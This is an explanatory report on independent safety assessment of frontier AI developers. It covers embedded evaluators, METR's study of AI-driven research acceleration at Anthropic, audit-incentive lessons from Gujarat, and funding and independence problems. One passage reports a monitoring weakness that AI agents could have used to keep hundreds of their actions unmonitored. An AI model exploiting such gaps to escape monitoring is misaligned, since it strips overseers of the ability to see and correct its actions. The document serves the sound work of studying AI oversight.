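OpenAI gives several reasons for the limits. It told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the assessors helped shape its procedures, which are meant to let them see a lot without exposing secrets or compromising their independence. It also says that some questions require long periods on site with sensitive systems, while evaluators can answer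 others by testing a released model or reading public documents.

The argument that different questions require different levels of access is fairly strong. Transluce doesn't need every engineer's messages to judge whether a set of alignment tests is any good, and giving outsiders access they don't need creates security risks for little benefit. But employee-like access lets evaluators discover questions that nobody thought to put in the contract. A METR researcher at Anthropic can follow up on an odd remark from a colleague, while Apollo would have to check whether the colleague was on the approved list and the subject was within the agreed scope.

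The lack of standards is a weaker reason, because Anthropic also lacked them and still gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's agreements were useful, and Nathan Calvin, who criticized the narrow scope of METR's assessment, also called them reasonable collaborations. But they did not give anyone employee-like access, so OpenAI had not yet kept Altman's promise.

### First findings at OpenAI

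Apollo's four-month embedding and Transluce's six-week one both run past mid-December, so their main results will come later. OpenAI had already tried a shorter embedding in the summer, and the evaluators published a summary in October. According to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Company employees accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI computers they used never left the premises.

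METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. Nobody could have found these by questioning a released chatbot. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what kind of redactions it made. Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement on that restriction.

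### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published a much larger study of Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the work began well before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Even so, the study is the best example so far of what an outsider can learn from this kind of access.

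From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this figure is also very uncertain.

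Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because METR included new models that the company had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that access to private data changed informed outsiders' minds.

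METR did not accept everything it heard inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and one person's productivity differs from the whole company's. It also warned that the benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

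Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its conclusions. For example, METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but the redactions covered its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR said it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

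McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up AI research, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The safety concern is serious, but his defense would be easier to accept if somebody other than Anthropic had judged which details were dangerous and which were only commercially sensitive. A second evaluator with access to the full report could do this without publishing any of it.

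METR's findings also bear on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is a plausible doubling of the pace of progress through automation. Until then, Anthropic had assessed itself against this threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is slightly below the threshold, but a doubling is well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, though she did not present this as METR's official finding.

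Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. If it concludes that it has, a heavily redacted risk report would need a full outside review.

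## Who chooses, pays and protects the assessor

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Most assessors of frontier AI likewise depend on the company they examine for the job, the access or the fee. The best evidence on how this affects an assessor's honesty comes from an experiment in India, in which economists stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

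### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, picked at random, they made four changes:

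- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

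At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the engineers' readings were. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who wanted to please a plant without attracting attention would invent numbers like these. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although the work cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

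Under the new system, the gap between the compliance rates reported by auditors and by engineers fell from 29 percentage points to 5. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still placed too many particle readings just below the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest firms.

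The plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

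### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that random assignment, higher fees and checks on auditors' work depend on one another. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can still take bribes. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency brings auditors business if plants choose them. Random assignment alone does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

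The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus began for the whole group at once. No randomly chosen plants had the other changes without the bonus, so the rise may have had another cause.

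Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Many proposals for AI auditing rely on the same safeguards, but they weren't enough in Gujarat while plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anybody checked the readings.

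### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI has much the same conflict of interest but largely lacks three things that made the reform work.

The engineers could check an auditor by measuring the same pollutant at the same place with the same equipment. AI assessors have no such settled measurement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, roughly halved when METR changed how it scored the same answers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says results vary more as assessors move from single models to groups of agents, and calls the situation "a mess". If two honest assessors disagree about a model, the second may be wrong. A bonus for agreeing with the second could then reward assessors for using the same methods as everyone else, even if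 those methods miss a danger.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms working in the first year of the experiment. A state that assigned assessors to frontier developers at random would have only a handful of qualified groups to choose from, and might send biology experts to examine a hacking risk.

Finally, the regulator acted on bad findings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. An honest report on an AI company is less likely to change the company's behaviour if nobody acts on it.

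The experiment applies more directly to New York's bias audits, where an auditor calculates a ratio from fixed records. The city could assign the auditors, pay them from a fee on employers, and have someone recalculate one audit in five. It could also look for ratios bunched just above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Bunching there would suggest that auditors were adjusting the numbers, whereas employers hiding bad audits would leave a gap below 0.8.

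Officials could at least check the parts of a frontier AI assessment that have a right answer, such as whether a sample of test results is genuine and whether the report mentions all the evidence the assessor received.

### Choosing the assessor

Frontier developers currently choose their own assessors. OpenAI often also approves the individual members of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI has an understandable reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models, since they could be spies or careless with secrets. But a company with this power could also reject someone for being a known critic, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason it had.

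In a 2024 open letter, researchers called for independent reviewers to handle applications for research access, partly to stop companies from selecting their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). A developer could still object on security grounds but would have to convince someone outside the company.

Whoever chooses the assessor needs to know which assessors are competent, and will have biases too. A government might favour assessors who share its politics, and a committee of experts might favour colleagues. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Microsoft also develops AI, but the concern is reasonable, because a single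 group assessing every developer would miss the same kinds of problems at each one.

### Paying the assessor

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens from developers, and only a developer can give it access to an unreleased model. It relies on developers' cooperation for most of its work. Of the 22 assessments METR lists, 19 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models outsiders can download and run without permission.

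An assessor that refuses payment may still share control of the wording with the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that statement, as AFP reports it, doesn't rule out donations from investors who aren't executives. A public list of large donors and their shares in AI companies would help readers judge METR's independence.

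Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says the urgency of the work justifies this for now, but that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It deserves credit for acknowledging the problem, though it has not said when the direct payments will end.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a pooled fund more than a year before the embedded evaluators, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

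The sums look adequate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so even $10 million could pay for several. But the formula needs work. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might owe very little, because rent doesn't count as capital spending.

Keeping the fund independent of developers is harder. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, convene the founding members and provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, companies that dislike the fund's choice of assessors can threaten to leave, so the fund would depend on developers as a group rather than individually. This is still an improvement, because a single company would find it harder to punish an assessor. A law requiring contributions would remove the threat of leaving.

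The Gujarat experiment doesn't fully test this arrangement because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The plants in the new system therefore didn't pay their auditors, even indirectly.

### Other business with the developer

An assessor that also earns money from the developer in other ways has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee for the assessment is fair. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

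Accenture's relationship with Anthropic raises the same concern. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so it gains if its clients trust AI models. Faculty's researchers have relevant experience of how companies use AI and may be scrupulous, but a damaging report from them could hurt another part of Accenture's business.

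The open letter on embedded evaluators, which researchers signed on the day Anthropic announced this arrangement, also sets conditions for an evaluator to count as "meaningfully independent". Frontier AI companies should not own it, govern it or do other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, though this depends on what counts as "significant". A partnership that brings in a small share of a large consulting firm's revenue may still matter greatly to the managers who run it. The letter would be easier to apply if it set a limit, such as a percentage of the evaluator's revenue, and specified whether it covers the whole firm or only the team doing the work.

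The condition on payment is clear, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. CNBC (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A long contract that the developer can't end early would reduce this worry, at least until renewal approached.

### Moving between assessor and developer

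Assessors need staff who understand how frontier models work, and many people who do have worked for a developer or would like to. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares in an AI company for some time, so they may have to keep those shares while assessing the company. An assessor who hopes to work there later has no shares to declare but may have just as strong a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

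Pay makes the problem worse. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the trend to regulators taking jobs in the industry they police. An entry-level economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in fields such as economics and philosophy. This comparison is with academics rather than evaluators, but developers recruit from both groups. Developers also let their staff see unreleased technology, which a university can't match.

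A waiting period before an assessor may join the developer would help. California dropped such a rule from its law on AI auditors. Some experts would refuse to become assessors with a waiting period, since a year away from the leading companies is a long time in this field. Assessment organisations could pay their former staff during that period, which would be expensive for a small non-profit but manageable for a common fund.

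Koivula and Tlaie also want developers to change assessors after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation isn't enough if the company picks the replacement, because it can move from one lenient auditor to the next.

### Licensing the auditors

Auditors who need a licence to work can lose it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the financial regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that did not become law.

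Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed something similar for AI in 2025. Governments would license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would bring the idea into federal law. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers and eventually insurers to it. This is plausible, because people are more likely to train for a job if the law guarantees demand for it. But Gujarat's law guaranteed demand too, and the resulting market rewarded cheap, lenient auditors.

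Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports its provision on verification organisations. OpenAI would face the checks, so its support is a reason to look closely at who writes the criteria and who can take a licence away, though it doesn't make the idea bad. A licensing body will learn little about auditors' honesty from their applications alone. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the body should also repeat some of their work without warning.

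### Protection for outside testers and inside sources

Independent researchers sometimes test products without the developer's permission, and the developer may close their accounts or sue them. More than 200 researchers signed a 2024 open letter asking for protection, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They wanted a "safe harbor" for people who test in good faith and follow established rules for reporting faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says the letter focused on models with millions of users.

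A safe harbor lets researchers choose questions that no developer would commission. But malicious users can claim to be researchers, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. A safe harbor also does little to protect embedded evaluators, whose main fear is losing access. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

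Employees who speak to assessors need protection as well. In another open letter from 2024, reproduced in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*, 13 current and former staff of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower laws fall short because they focus on illegal conduct. Many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law. For example, an employee who tells an evaluator that a safety test was too easy may be reporting an important problem that breaks no law.

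### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he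 denies. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter describes. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

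*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the case concerned confidential information the three had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The commentary adds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's evidence.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke a rule, and the researchers could be right that OpenAI would have ignored the breach if they had been less critical. Balesni publicly invited the company to state its specific concerns. By staying silent, OpenAI protects confidential information and perhaps the researchers' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from testing its account.

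The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Korbak's post. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

Their other fear, that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, is harder to check. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

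Without discussing the case, OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an embedded assessor. It could also promise that someone independent will review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor.

### Non-profits, companies, governments and rivals

Each kind of organisation that assesses frontier AI has its own weaknesses, so a developer's critics and defenders can both find reasons to distrust any assessor.

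| Kind of assessor | Examples | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | METR, Redwood Research | Mostly donors | No need to please a paying client | Small staff, and access depends on the developer |
| Commercial firm | Accenture's Faculty, Vals AI | Clients and investors | Can expand quickly | Wants more business |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Doesn't need the developer's money | Politicians can change its access or priorities |
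| Rival developer | Anthropic and OpenAI, testing each other | The rival itself | Has the skills and equipment | Has a stake in the result |

The non-profits are growing fast from a small base. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that big banks get teams of resident examiners. His company sells security services, but the point is fair, because METR's six researchers at Anthropic will have to leave a lot unread.

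Commercial firms have access to much more money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, about 15 times what METR received in 2024. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. If commercial money continues to grow faster than donations, the assessors with the most business to lose may also have the best staffing.

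Government institutes avoid that problem but depend on politics. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, as TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports. The block, imposed by Washington, had prevented the institute from doing part of its job. The institute also considers the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

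Governments can stop a release, which no other assessor can do. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, according to several news outlets cited by Hashim. Hashim supported government action but complained that there was no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. If an assessor with that much power publishes no criteria, its decisions are opaque to the public and can be hard for developers to predict.

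Rival developers have the expertise that governments and non-profits struggle to hire. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their own safety tests on each other's public models, run with some of the external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* also reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models generally good at respecting the order of priority among instructions, but that they did less well when testers tried to get round their built-in safeguards.

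Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is fairly credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. Criticism of a competitor deserves more suspicion. So would a series of exchanges in which both sides were always polite, since each would know that the other was about to publish results about it. Canada's government warns departments that review each other's systems about the same risk. The two companies also tested models that were already public, and both had released newer ones by the time the results appeared.

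Rival developers may be most useful for work that few others have the equipment to do, such as the retraining experiments that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Someone else should then decide what the rivals test, and should publish the results.
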